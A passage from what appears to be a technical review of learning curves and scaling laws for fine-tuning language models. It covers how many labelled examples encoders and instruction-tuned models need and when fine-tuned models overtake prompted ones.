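*LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theoretical explanation of the transition, based on an upper bound on the test loss of a fine-tuned transformer. The bound consists mainly of the training loss and two terms that shrink as the number of examples $n$ grows, one in proportion to $n^{-3/4}$ and the other to $n^{-\beta_3}$, where $\beta_3$ depends on the model and the task. The paper attributes the pre-power phase to the first term and the power phase to the second. In this account, the loss is at first very sensitive to small changes in the weights, which slows adaptation, and becomes less sensitive with more data.

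This explanation is incomplete because the two terms alone cannot produce a curve that begins shallow and steepens. On logarithmic axes, a sum of two power laws is steepest at the start and then flattens, as a power law with a floor does. An upper limit on the loss also need not have the same shape as the loss. The rectified law is still mainly a description that fits well, though one of its parameters has a plausible interpretation.

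### Three effects a pretraining objective can have

Suppose a different pretraining objective raises the invented model's $D_l$ from 20 to 40 and changes nothing else. To match the new model fine-tuned on $D$ examples, the original needs $D'$ examples, where $\sqrt{D'} = \sqrt{D} + 20$.

| Examples for the new model | Examples for the original to match it | Lead in examples | Lead in loss at equal data |
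|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 14,400 | 4,400 | 0.02 |

As the number of labelled examples increases, the new model's lead in loss almost disappears, but its lead measured in examples grows elevenfold. The data advantage, which is a ratio, falls from 4 at 400 examples to 1.44 at 10,000. Studies of the same two curves could therefore report that the new objective's benefit vanishes or keeps growing with more data, depending on the measure they use.

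A larger $D_l$ gives a model a head start. A pretraining objective could instead make each new example help more, or lower the loss the model ends at. The table below shows the loss when one parameter of the invented model is changed at a time.

| Labelled examples | 0 | 400 | 3,600 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Head start ($D_l = 40$) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
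| Faster rate ($\beta = 0.6$) | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Better ceiling ($E = 0.35$) | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

With 400 examples, each of the three improved models has a data advantage between 3 and 4 over the original, and their losses are too similar to distinguish them at that size alone. With 10,000 examples, the data advantage is 1.4 for the head start, 6.3 for the faster rate and 139 for the better ceiling. Beyond about 12,800 examples, the model with the better ceiling has a loss below 0.5, which the original could not reach with any amount of data.

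A head start matters to someone with a few hundred labels and hardly at all to someone with a million, while a better ceiling matters to both. When two models' scores converge as labels are added, as those of ERNIE 2.0 and RoBERTa do in a comparison discussed later, the most natural explanation is that one model had a head start.

A model can also have a faster rate in a milder sense, where $\beta$ stays the same but each labelled example is worth, say, three of the other model's. The data advantage is then the same factor at every training-set size.

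### Predicting the rest of a curve

Lin and colleagues wanted to choose the best of many models for a task without fine-tuning all of them on the full dataset. Their method, "Accept then Stop", uses the straight part of the curve. It fine-tunes a model on all the data the budget allows, then on half of that, then on a quarter, and so on. After three results, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of size and loss. It accepts further results until one deviates from the line by more than five times the typical scatter, which they take as a sign of the pre-power phase. It then extends the line to the full dataset. Because the sizes keep halving, all the runs together take at most twice as much computation as the largest run alone.

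With a budget of 1/512 of the data, the straight line's predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the models' true results on the full datasets. Ranking the models by their loss on the small sample gave 0.39, and ranking them by number of weights gave −0.03. Fitting the rectified law itself to the same small samples gave 0.59, worse than the straight line, because a formula can describe a complete curve very well and still be hard to estimate from the curve's early points. The straight line also fails if every sample size within the budget lies in the pre-power phase.

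Ranking models by the small sample fails because their learning curves can cross. In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, a Cerebras-GPT model with 256 million weights looked best with around 10,000 examples, but LaMini-GPT, an instruction-tuned model with 124 million weights, was best on the full dataset. A difference in $D_l$ alone could not produce this crossing, so the models must also have differed in rate or ceiling.

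Zeng and colleagues replaced the fitted constant $D_l$ with a quantity that they calculate from the model's gradients and the length of training. On 14 models and three datasets, their typical error in predicting the loss was between 0.017 and 0.036, against 0.087 to 0.150 for the rectified law. The choice of models improved much less. The correlation with true results rose from 0.75 to 0.78 on one dataset and by similar amounts on the other two. (A method discussed later also uses gradients, to predict how many examples a model will need.)

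Floors are particularly hard to extrapolate because by definition they lie beyond the data. The same is true of ceilings, such as the 99.9% accuracy fitted to the encoder described earlier. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by using its fitted power law only between sizes it tested.

### Effective data transferred

An earlier approach expresses the benefit of pretraining directly as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained decoders to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, some from pretraining on English text, and some from pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each fine-tuned model they asked how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective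 data transferred, $D_T$, and found that

$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\,\alpha}\, N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $N$ the number of weights, leaving out the embeddings. ($\beta$ here is an exponent for model size, not the rate at which the loss falls.)

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

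For a model with 40 million weights, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 142 million characters, roughly 470 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 off the measured curves for the same case, so the formula is accurate to within a factor of about two. With ten times as much Python, $D_T$ rises to about 215 million characters but is only 72 times the fine-tuning data. In the invented example, too, the lead counted in examples grew while the data advantage fell.

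Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data raised $k$ elevenfold and roughly halved $\alpha$. For the same small model, pretraining on this mixture transferred 3.8 times as much effective data as pretraining on text alone when the model was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and about twice as much with 300 million. Pretraining on data closer to the task therefore helped more, but its relative advantage shrank as task data increased.

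Pretraining could do harm when Python data was plentiful. Models with about a million weights did worse after pretraining than models trained from scratch, even with many times the data they could use. In the terms used above, the pretrained models had a head start but a worse ceiling. Hernandez and colleagues called this effect ossification. They had not tuned their training settings for fine-tuning, though, and thought that better settings might remove it.

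The formula holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce, and with no fine-tuning data it gives zero transfer, where the rectified law gives $D_l^{1/\beta}$ examples. A more serious limit here is that Hernandez and colleagues counted characters of unlabelled code rather than labelled examples. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted a law of the same kind to non-language tasks with a fixed output. On six tasks that use recordings of the heart's electrical activity, pretrained models always needed less task data than models trained from scratch, and the reduction was largest where the task was closest to the pretraining.

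### Model size and the amount of pretraining

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied labelled data directly. They pretrained decoders with 1 to 16 billion weights and fine-tuned them on two translation tasks and on summarisation. They found that the loss followed a multiplicative law,

$$L(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}\, D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $D$ is the number of labelled examples and $X$ is either the number of weights or the number of tokens in pretraining. Under this law, doubling $X$ reduces the excess loss by the same proportion whatever the number of labels. It is therefore worth a fixed multiple of the labelled data, $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The table gives this multiple for models in which all weights were trained.

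| Task | Exponent, model size | Exponent, pretraining data | Exponent, labelled examples | Doubling model size is worth | Doubling pretraining data is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 11 × the labels | 2.6 × the labels |
| English to Chinese | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 5.4 × | 2.3 × |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 6.8 × | 2.4 × |

Model size thus helped more than pretraining data on all three tasks, and both helped more than labels did. The exponents for labels are so small that halving the excess loss by labelling alone would take about 100 times as many examples for German and nearly 3,000 times as many for summarisation. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, extra labels helped even less, with exponents between 0.025 and 0.081.

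The estimate for pretraining data is the less reliable of the two. Zhang and colleagues took snapshots from a single run of the 1-billion-weight model, before its learning rate had finished falling, instead of pretraining a separate model on each amount of text. Fully trained models might have given a different exponent.

The multiplicative law has no term for a head start, which would have been very hard to detect in these experiments. The smallest training sets had 8,000 examples with LoRA and 100,000 to a million when all weights were trained. For the invented model with $D_l = 20$, $\sqrt{D}$ is 316 at 100,000 examples, so the effect of $D_l$ would be very small. Someone with 500 labels cannot assume that doubling the size of the model helps as much as having five or eleven times as many labels.

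Zhang and colleagues also tested an additive law, $L = A/X^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta} + E$. Under this law, the model-size term doesn't shrink as labels are added, so a larger model can reach a lower loss even with unlimited labels. Under the multiplicative law, a larger model needs fewer labels to reach a given loss, but the lowest achievable loss is the same for every model size. The results only weakly favour the multiplicative law. Its average error in predicting results for untested model sizes was 0.0048 on English to German, against 0.0079 for the additive law, but on summarisation the additive law was slightly better, with 0.013 against 0.014.

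Two studies from 2026 strengthen the case for the multiplicative law. In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, Fu and Zhan (2026) fine-tuned five sizes of BERT to find passages relevant to a search query, using seven training sets of 5,000 to 320,000 labelled pairs. They trained each model until its loss on held-out data began to rise, and recorded the lowest loss. The multiplicative law explained 99% of the variation in these losses, and the additive law 96%. Fitted only to the three smallest models with at most 80,000 pairs, the multiplicative law predicted the losses of the two largest models with 160,000 and 320,000 pairs to within 4.5% on average.

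O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on customer data at the AI company Baseten. Tripling the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss by about 20% on one dataset and about 8% on another. On each dataset, the percentage reduction was nearly the same for all three model sizes, as the multiplicative law implies. If the floor is zero, the exponents are about 0.20 and 0.08, close to the range that Zhang and colleagues found.

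The studies differ on how much a larger model helps. Fu and Zhan's exponents were 0.16 for model size and 0.21 for labelled pairs, so doubling the model's size lowered the loss only as much as using 1.7 times as many labelled pairs. Their largest model had 86 million weights apart from its embeddings, less than a tenth of Zhang and colleagues' smallest, and the two studies also used different tasks and types of model. Even so, a larger encoder could make up for a shortage of labels. The BERT with 86 million weights reached a loss of 0.690 with roughly 20,000 pairs, while one with 26 million reached 0.720 with roughly 40,000.

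Fu and Zhan found that a floor of zero fit best. They suggest that a large enough model with enough data might capture everything relevant to the task. It is at least as likely that 320,000 pairs were too few to reveal a floor.

### When more pretraining stops helping

Most developers choose among existing models, whose pretraining ranges from modest to very long. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer pretraining keeps improving a model. They trained over 100 decoders with up to 4 billion weights, with a separate run for each amount of pretraining text. In one series, they pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 20 to 320 billion tokens, trained it on a further 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Its accuracy, taking the majority answer of 16 attempts, was about 8% after 20 billion tokens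 of pretraining, 14% after 80 billion and 16% after 320 billion. Gains flattened at around 80 to 160 tokens per weight, and scores on some tasks outside mathematics then fell.

This fits the small exponents for pretraining data that Zhang and colleagues found, since their model with 1 billion weights had also seen 84 to 283 tokens per weight. But in Qi and colleagues' results, a larger model needed enough pretraining before its size helped, and a separate exponent for each factor would miss that dependence. After 80 billion tokens, a model with 4 billion weights scored 13.2%, slightly below the smaller model's 14.1%. After 160 billion, it scored 26.4% and the smaller model 14.2%.

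Because the number of labelled examples was the same throughout that comparison, it cannot show whether longer pretraining gave a head start, a faster rate or a better ceiling. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, separated the first two, though with unlabelled text in both stages. In more than 450 runs they pretrained decoders on $D_1$ tokens of web text and then trained them on $D_2$ further tokens, for example of code or mathematics. The final loss followed

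$$L = A\, D_1^{-\alpha_1}\, D_2^{-(\alpha_2 - \alpha_3 \log D_1)} + E.$$

More pretraining lowered the loss at the start of the second stage but also reduced the exponent for $D_2$, so the model improved more slowly. Leaving out this interaction raised the error of the fit by about 80% for the mathematical text. Taken literally, the formula implies that a less pretrained model would eventually overtake a more pretrained one. Liew and Kato looked for this in very long runs, but noise made the results inconclusive.

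*Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) gives a theoretical result that points in the opposite direction. It proves that, for a particular method of learning a shared representation from many tasks, more pretraining data makes the error on a new task fall faster with the number of examples, with the exponent approaching an ideal value. A faster rate is therefore possible in principle, but the method was designed to achieve it and differs from ordinary language-model pretraining. Liew and Kato's experiments are closer to practice, but they used billions of tokens in the second stage, and Liew and Kato warn that smaller datasets, such as those for instruction tuning, are harder to analyse in this way.

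### From loss to task scores

All these laws describe losses or error variances, whereas the 95% rule and most published comparisons use scores such as accuracy. Accuracy can level off while the loss is still falling, because the loss depends on the probability the model gives the correct label, while accuracy depends only on whether that label gets the highest probability. If a two-class classifier raises the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9, its loss on that example falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but its accuracy does not change.

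How closely the loss tracks task quality varies by study. Across Fu and Zhan's 35 combinations of model and training-set size, the loss correlated almost perfectly with standard measures of search quality (−0.98 to −0.99). Zhang and colleagues found similarly strong correlations in most of their settings, but only −0.18 between the loss and translation quality when they varied the size of fully fine-tuned English-to-German models. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, the loss began to rise after about two passes over the same 5,000 examples, and on the harder tasks it ended 40% to 120% higher, while the quality of the answers, as rated by an automated judge, held steady or improved.

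The link between pretraining loss and task scores is looser still. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

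## How many examples small encoder models have needed

Encoders with roughly 100 to 400 million parameters have often come close to their best scores on two-class and three-class tasks after a few hundred labelled examples. They have needed thousands for tasks with dozens of classes or with rare classes.

### RoBERTa-large on political and news texts

The scores of RoBERTa-large (355 million weights) began to level off above 500 examples on the four tasks in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*. The table gives macro F1 with the full training sets, averaged over three seeds, beside the score for always choosing the most common class.

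| Task | Classes | Full training set | RoBERTa-large | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of *New York Times* articles on the US economy | 2 | about 1,170 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Tweets for or against a Supreme Court nominee | 2 | about 1,170 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Anger in German political texts | 2 | about 7,770 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| How strongly parties oppose the EU | 3 | about 3,150 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

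Macro F1 rose quickly at first on every task, and according to the study, 200 to 500 examples is the best compromise between labelling effort and performance. But the full training sets for the economy articles and the tweets have fewer than 1,200 examples, so those curves end soon after they seem to flatten. Each test set also had only 200 items, which gives a standard error of about 1.9 points at 92% accuracy, so a gain of a point or two between 500 and 1,000 examples could easily go unnoticed.

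In the EU task, 83% of the texts belong to one class, moderate opposition. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, RoBERTa-large gave nearly every text that label, so its accuracy was high but its macro F1 was low. Even with all the training data, its macro F1 levelled off at 0.72, whereas DeBERTa-v3-large, a later encoder with 435 million weights, reached 0.82 with the same labels.

A few hundred examples also seem to be enough for some medical texts. Clinical projects typically annotate 200 to 500 documents, usually without justifying the number. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) concluded that BERT's representations support effective classification with as few as 600 documents. It also linked the shape of the learning curve to the documents' vocabulary, and suggested that selecting more relevant documents may help more than increasing their number.

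Newer encoders may learn more from the same labels. In *Function-based Labels for Complementary Recommendation* (2025), ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, reached a macro F1 of 0.91 on a small hand-labelled dataset for recommending products that go together, compared with about 0.82 for logistic regression and about 0.71 for a small convolutional network. The comparison used only one training-set size, so it doesn't show at what point more labels would stop improving ModernBERT's score.

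### More classes

A classification head has a separate row of weights for each class and needs examples of that class to learn those weights. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured the performance of DeBERTa-v3-large with 3 to 150 classes. They trained it on between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples and on the full training sets, drawing five samples at each size.

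CLINC150, the dataset with 150 classes, consists of requests to a digital assistant, which the model sorts by what the user wants. With 100 labels, which left 50 classes without a training example, macro F1 was about 0.22. Macro F1 was 0.81 with 2,500 labels, or about 17 per class, and 0.98 with all 14,939. Under the 95% rule, the target is 0.93, so the saturation point is above 2,500 labels. On financial sentiment, with three classes, the same model reached 0.75 with roughly 230 labels and 0.87 with all 3,090.

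These scores overstate the encoder's performance on CLINC150 because it chose among only 18 or 19 candidate classes for each request, always including the correct one. With all 150 classes to choose from, it would probably have needed still more labels.

### Rare classes

When classes are uneven, a large training set can still contain very few examples of one class. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) tested how few examples of a class the smaller BERT model needs. The task was named entity recognition, in which the model labels each word as part of the name of a person, place, organisation or other entity, or as none of these. The researchers removed all but a fixed number of the training sentences that contained place names from a news dataset. They did the same for miscellaneous names in that dataset, and for DNA and proteins in a biomedical one.

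On the news dataset, BERT needed at least 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all. Its F1 score then rose quickly and flattened at around 100 examples. On the biomedical dataset, it needed almost 50 examples, and its score flattened later.

One likely reason is that training lowers the average loss over all examples, so never predicting a class with ten examples among thousands raises that loss very little. The researchers also tested ProtoBERT, which averages BERT's vectors for the examples of each class and assigns each new word to the class with the nearest average. ProtoBERT consistently did better than ordinary fine-tuning when a class had few examples. Its training also sampled rare classes more often, so either change may have helped, but the result suggests that part of the 25-example threshold comes from the training method.

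Wrong labels reduced BERT's performance much less than scarce labels did. Randomly changing 30% of the labels in the news dataset lowered the model's validation score by only 0.9%, as long as training stopped before it began to memorise the errors.

These thresholds indicate roughly how large a random sample has to be. In the EU task, the two rarer classes each make up about 9% of the texts, so a sample of 50 contains four or five examples of each. Getting 25 examples of each takes about 290 texts, and getting 100 takes about 1,150. In the argument-mining corpus, the rarest class, sentences that support the topic, makes up 19%, so about 520 sentences would contain 100 examples. But the thresholds come from labelling single words and may be different for whole sentences.

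### Tasks that relate two texts

Many film reviews contain a word such as "awful" that shows whether the review is positive or negative. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model has to learn a relation between them, because no single word is enough. In the 2020 experiments described earlier, the larger BERT was still only 67.5% accurate on MNLI, a three-class task of this kind, after training on 1,000 examples.

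Recent encoders fine-tuned on a few hundred labels can also score well below methods trained on more data. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large on 500 labels for each of 13 tasks. They compared the better model on each task with the method from the task's source paper, which had generally used the full training set. On EZ-STANCE, where the model judges a social-media post's position towards a target, the encoder's macro F1 was 69.8 and the published method's was 81.2. On INLI, a four-class inference task, the accuracies were 85.9% and 92.4%.

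If the published scores were the highest the encoders could reach, neither task would have been saturated at 500 labels under the 95% rule. But some of the published methods used other models, so more labels alone might not bring the encoders up to those scores.

### When labels run into the millions

Wang, Khabsa and Ma (2020), in *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain*, followed the curve much further. Their task was to predict the number of stars, from one to five, that a reviewer had given. They had 6.7 million reviews from Yelp and two sets of Amazon reviews, with 11.9 and 18.6 million. They compared RoBERTa with LSTMs, the older type of network that Howard and Ruder had used. These are the accuracies on Yelp for RoBERTa-large and for a four-layer LSTM trained from scratch:

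| Training reviews (approximate) | 60,000 | 600,000 | 1.8 million | 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (%) | 76.4 | 77.9 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| LSTM (%) | 67.4 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| Gap (points) | 9.1 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

LSTMs with no pretrained parts finished about 1.3 points behind RoBERTa-large on the Amazon reviews and 2.5 points behind on Yelp. Wang and colleagues say the gap narrows to within 1%, but that is true only on the Amazon reviews, for LSTMs that used RoBERTa's pretrained token vectors as input.

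Pretraining still greatly reduced the number of labels needed. RoBERTa-large did as well with 60,000 Yelp reviews as the LSTM did with 6 million, a data advantage of about 100 times. Howard and Ruder had found advantages of 10 and 20 times with 100 labels. A head start alone would not explain the larger figure, because the advantage from a head start shrinks towards one as labels accumulate. The LSTM must also have improved more slowly with added labels or had a lower ceiling. Its size could be the reason, since it had 4.8 million weights and RoBERTa-large had 304 million, excluding embeddings. Training a large transformer from scratch on the same reviews would have shown how much of the difference was due to pretraining.

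RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose only slightly over this range. With 60,000 reviews it reached 97% of its best accuracy, and a hundred times as many added 2.4 points, though that removed about a tenth of its errors. Labels on this scale usually come with the data, as star ratings do with reviews, and few people would pay annotators for so many.

The LSTM was also about 30 times faster than RoBERTa-large on an ordinary processor, so someone who has millions of labelled examples and needs quick answers might accept its lower accuracy.

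### Break-even points in 2024

Developers can also skip fine-tuning and describe the task to a large language model in a prompt. The break-even point is the number of labelled examples at which a small fine-tuned model performs as well as the prompted one.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, looked at how many labelled examples small fine-tuned models need to outperform larger prompted models on eight datasets. They fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on increasingly large samples, repeating each experiment 100 times. The prompted models were GPT-4o-mini and five open models with up to 13 billion weights. Some prompts contained only instructions, and others also included labelled examples.

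Pecher and colleagues give two break-even points. The earlier one is where the fine-tuned model's average macro F1 overtakes the prompted model's. The later one is where the fine-tuned model's average minus one standard deviation overtakes the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation. At that later point, if both scores vary equally and follow a normal distribution, a single run of the fine-tuned model beats a single run of the prompted model about 92% of the time.

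The table compares the best fine-tuned encoder with the best prompted model. "None" means the encoder never reached the stricter point, even with the full dataset.

| Task | Classes | Instructions only: average | With variance | Examples in prompt: average | With variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST2) | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
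| Grammatical judgement (CoLA) | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | none |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | none |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| Question type (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | none |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report that fine-tuned models need about 100 labels on average to match prompted models, but the number ranges from 30 to 9,000 across tasks. Taking variance in scores into account typically doubles or triples it. The prompted models' scores varied a good deal with the choice of examples in the prompt, which is why fine-tuned models sometimes cannot match them under this stricter comparison.

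BoolQ, which requires the model to read a passage and a question about it together, needed the most labels to break even with prompts that contained only instructions. It was also the slowest of 30 tasks to improve in the study of an 8-billion-weight model described earlier. Relating two texts does not always take so many labels, since the paraphrase task also involves two texts and had the same break-even point as film reviews.

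The jump for film reviews, from 350 labels to 9,000, probably has more to do with how flat the encoder's curve is. The invented classifier from earlier gains only half a point between 6,400 and 25,600 examples. If a prompted competitor improved from 85% to 85.5%, the break-even point would move from 6,400 examples to 25,600. So small improvements in prompted models can make old break-even points obsolete.

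Some comparisons from 2024 also underrated the prompted models. The study of political and news texts reported that GPT-4 got only 20% of the anger task right and Claude 3 Opus only 15%. Scores so far below chance on a two-class task suggest that the labels were swapped. With the answers reversed, the models would have scored 80% and 85%, close to RoBERTa-large's 88%.

In the EU task, the middle category covered criticism of EU policies and calls for reform, but the prompt labelled it "Pro-Leave demands". Someone can want the EU to reform without wanting to leave it, and the prompt didn't explain what the label meant. The prompted models classified at most 38% of the examples correctly.

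### Break-even points in 2026

The prompted models of late 2026 are harder to beat. Iqbal and colleagues compared DeBERTa-v3-large with Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without training on the task. The last column shows the range in which DeBERTa-v3-large's lead first became statistically clear.

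| Task | Classes | Jev, macro F1 | DeBERTa-v3-large, all labels | Labels needed to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 100 to 250 |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 250 to 500 |
| Question type (TREC) | 6 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests (HWU64) | 64 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 | not reached with 14,939 |

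Both studies used TREC. In Pecher and colleagues' 2024 study, a small encoder overtook the best model prompted with instructions alone after about 30 labelled examples. In Iqbal and colleagues' 2026 study, a much larger encoder needed about 765, some 25 times as many, for its average score to match Jev's. Better prompts may explain part of the increase, because Pecher and colleagues gave their models only the class names, such as "Entity" and "Expression", while Iqbal and colleagues added a sentence describing each class.

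The studies seem to disagree about how the number of classes affects the number of labels an encoder needs to match a prompted model. Pecher and colleagues found that two-class tasks needed the most labels, but in the 2026 results, tasks with more classes needed more. This break-even point depends on the prompted model as much as on the encoder. The prompted models of 2024 were weak on several tasks with many classes, so even a poorly trained encoder could beat them. Jev is close to the highest achievable score on CLINC150, so a fine-tuned model has almost no room to do better. The encoder's learning curve is a better guide to how many labels the encoder itself needs, and on that measure more classes do require more labels.

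The 2026 figures leave out some of the labels that the encoder used. At every training-set size, Iqbal and colleagues used a separate set of 498 to 2,994 labelled examples to choose the learning rate and the best version of the model. For hate speech, this set had 1,921 examples, in addition to the 100 to 250 used for training.

Jev did less well on a wider range of tasks. Šuppa and Kopčan used it in place of the original models in published papers, on 46 test sets. With a prompt and no labels, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of them. It did so on only 4 of the 38 test sets where the published method had been trained on the paper's own labels.

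Shortfalls occurred most often because annotators had followed a rule that can't be inferred from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, "Incitement to Violence" includes posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label to 85 posts and the annotators to 150. A model can learn such rules from labelled examples even when nobody has written them down. However, when Šuppa and Kopčan stated the rules in Jev's questions, its scores rose by only 2.5 points on average, so unstated rules probably explain only part of the shortfall.

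Strong general models do not always clearly outperform small encoders in less common languages either. In *NEPSEE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.019 higher than NepBERTa, a fine-tuned Nepali encoder, at sorting Nepali sentences into three sentiment classes. The difference was not statistically significant.

For someone with a few hundred labels, a larger model fine-tuned on the same labels may now be the stronger competitor to a small encoder. On the 13 tasks where Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 training labels, the encoders closed a median of 59% of the gap between Jev's score without labels and the published score. Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter decoder, closed 97% after fine-tuning with LoRA. Training it took about an hour per task on a data-centre GPU, compared with about 20 minutes for the encoders.

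## How many examples instruction-tuned models need, and how to predict it

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many labelled tasks, each described by a written instruction, so that it can attempt a new task from the description alone. Fine-tuning on the new task then starts from a model that may already do it fairly well, but still takes from a few dozen to thousands of examples, depending on the task.

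### Thirty tasks, one model

In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel fine-tuned all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, using seven training-set sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. Most tasks were classification or multiple-choice questions, on subjects from medicine and law to logic puzzles. Every run could take up to 500 updates regardless of training-set size, so the smallest sets did not have the shortage of updates that distorted older BERT curves.

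Average accuracy before fine-tuning was 49%. The table shows how many points fine-tuning added. (The paper calls these figures accuracies, but they fit its other results only as gains over the untuned model.)

| Labelled examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain (points) | 15.5 | 18.0 | 23.3 | 32.2 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 41.5 |

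Roughly the first 140 examples produced half of the gain seen at 5,000, and the first 2,000 produced 95% of it. Individual tasks differed a lot from this average. On some, accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples, while on others it barely changed until the training set passed a certain size, then rose steeply.

Some of the early gain probably has little to do with the task. On RTE, which has two possible answers, the untuned model scored 26%, far worse than guessing. Je and Raffel counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so the model may often have failed because it worded its answer differently. A few dozen examples are enough to teach it the expected wording.

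### The area under the curve

To compare tasks, Je and Raffel rescaled each learning curve. The untuned model's accuracy counts as 0, and the best attainable accuracy counts as 1. For the latter they used either human accuracy or the model's own best result, whichever was higher. The horizontal axis is logarithmic and runs from 0 to 1 as well, so that $n$ labelled examples lie at

$$x = \frac{\log_2 n}{\log_2 5000}.$$

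Their measure is the area under this curve (AUC). The AUC is near 1 if the model reaches its best score on a task almost at once, 0.5 if it gains equally from every doubling of the data, and near 0 if almost all the improvement comes at the end.

| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Best accuracy after (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about a sequence of events | 25 | 100 | 0.77 |
| Counting objects in a sentence | 25 | 97 | 0.52 |
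| Detecting toxic prompts | 88 | 97 | 0.49 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 25 | 65 | 0.38 |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 20 | 95 | 0.26 |
| Film-review sentiment | 89 | 95 | 0.24 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 85 | 90 | 0.17 |

Accuracy before fine-tuning poorly predicts how fast a task improves. Four of these tasks started at 20% to 25% accuracy, but their AUCs ranged from 0.26 to 0.77. Across all 30 tasks, the correlation between starting accuracy and AUC was only −0.31. Repeating the experiment with two other random seeds changed the AUC by a median of less than 0.02.

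An AUC can be turned back into an approximate curve. Je and Raffel used

$$f(n) = x^p, \qquad p = \frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{\text{AUC}},$$

because the area under $x^p$ between 0 and 1 is $1/(p+1)$, which equals the AUC for this choice of $p$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of examples needed to reach a share $y$ of the attainable gain:

$$n = 5000^{\,y^{1/p}}.$$

| AUC | 50% of the gain | 80% of the gain | 95% of the gain |
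|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 860 | 2,700 | 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 910 | 3,300 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 160 | 1,900 |

The last column should be read with caution, because the formula probably puts the 95% point too late for many tasks. The formula has no plateau, so every curve reaches its maximum at exactly 5,000 examples, and a curve with an AUC of 0.5 is a straight line on the logarithmic axis up to that point. At the average AUC of 0.42, the formula assigns 11% of the gain to the last doubling, from 2,500 to 5,000 examples. In the measured averages, that doubling supplied 3%.

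### Predicting the curve from 32 labels

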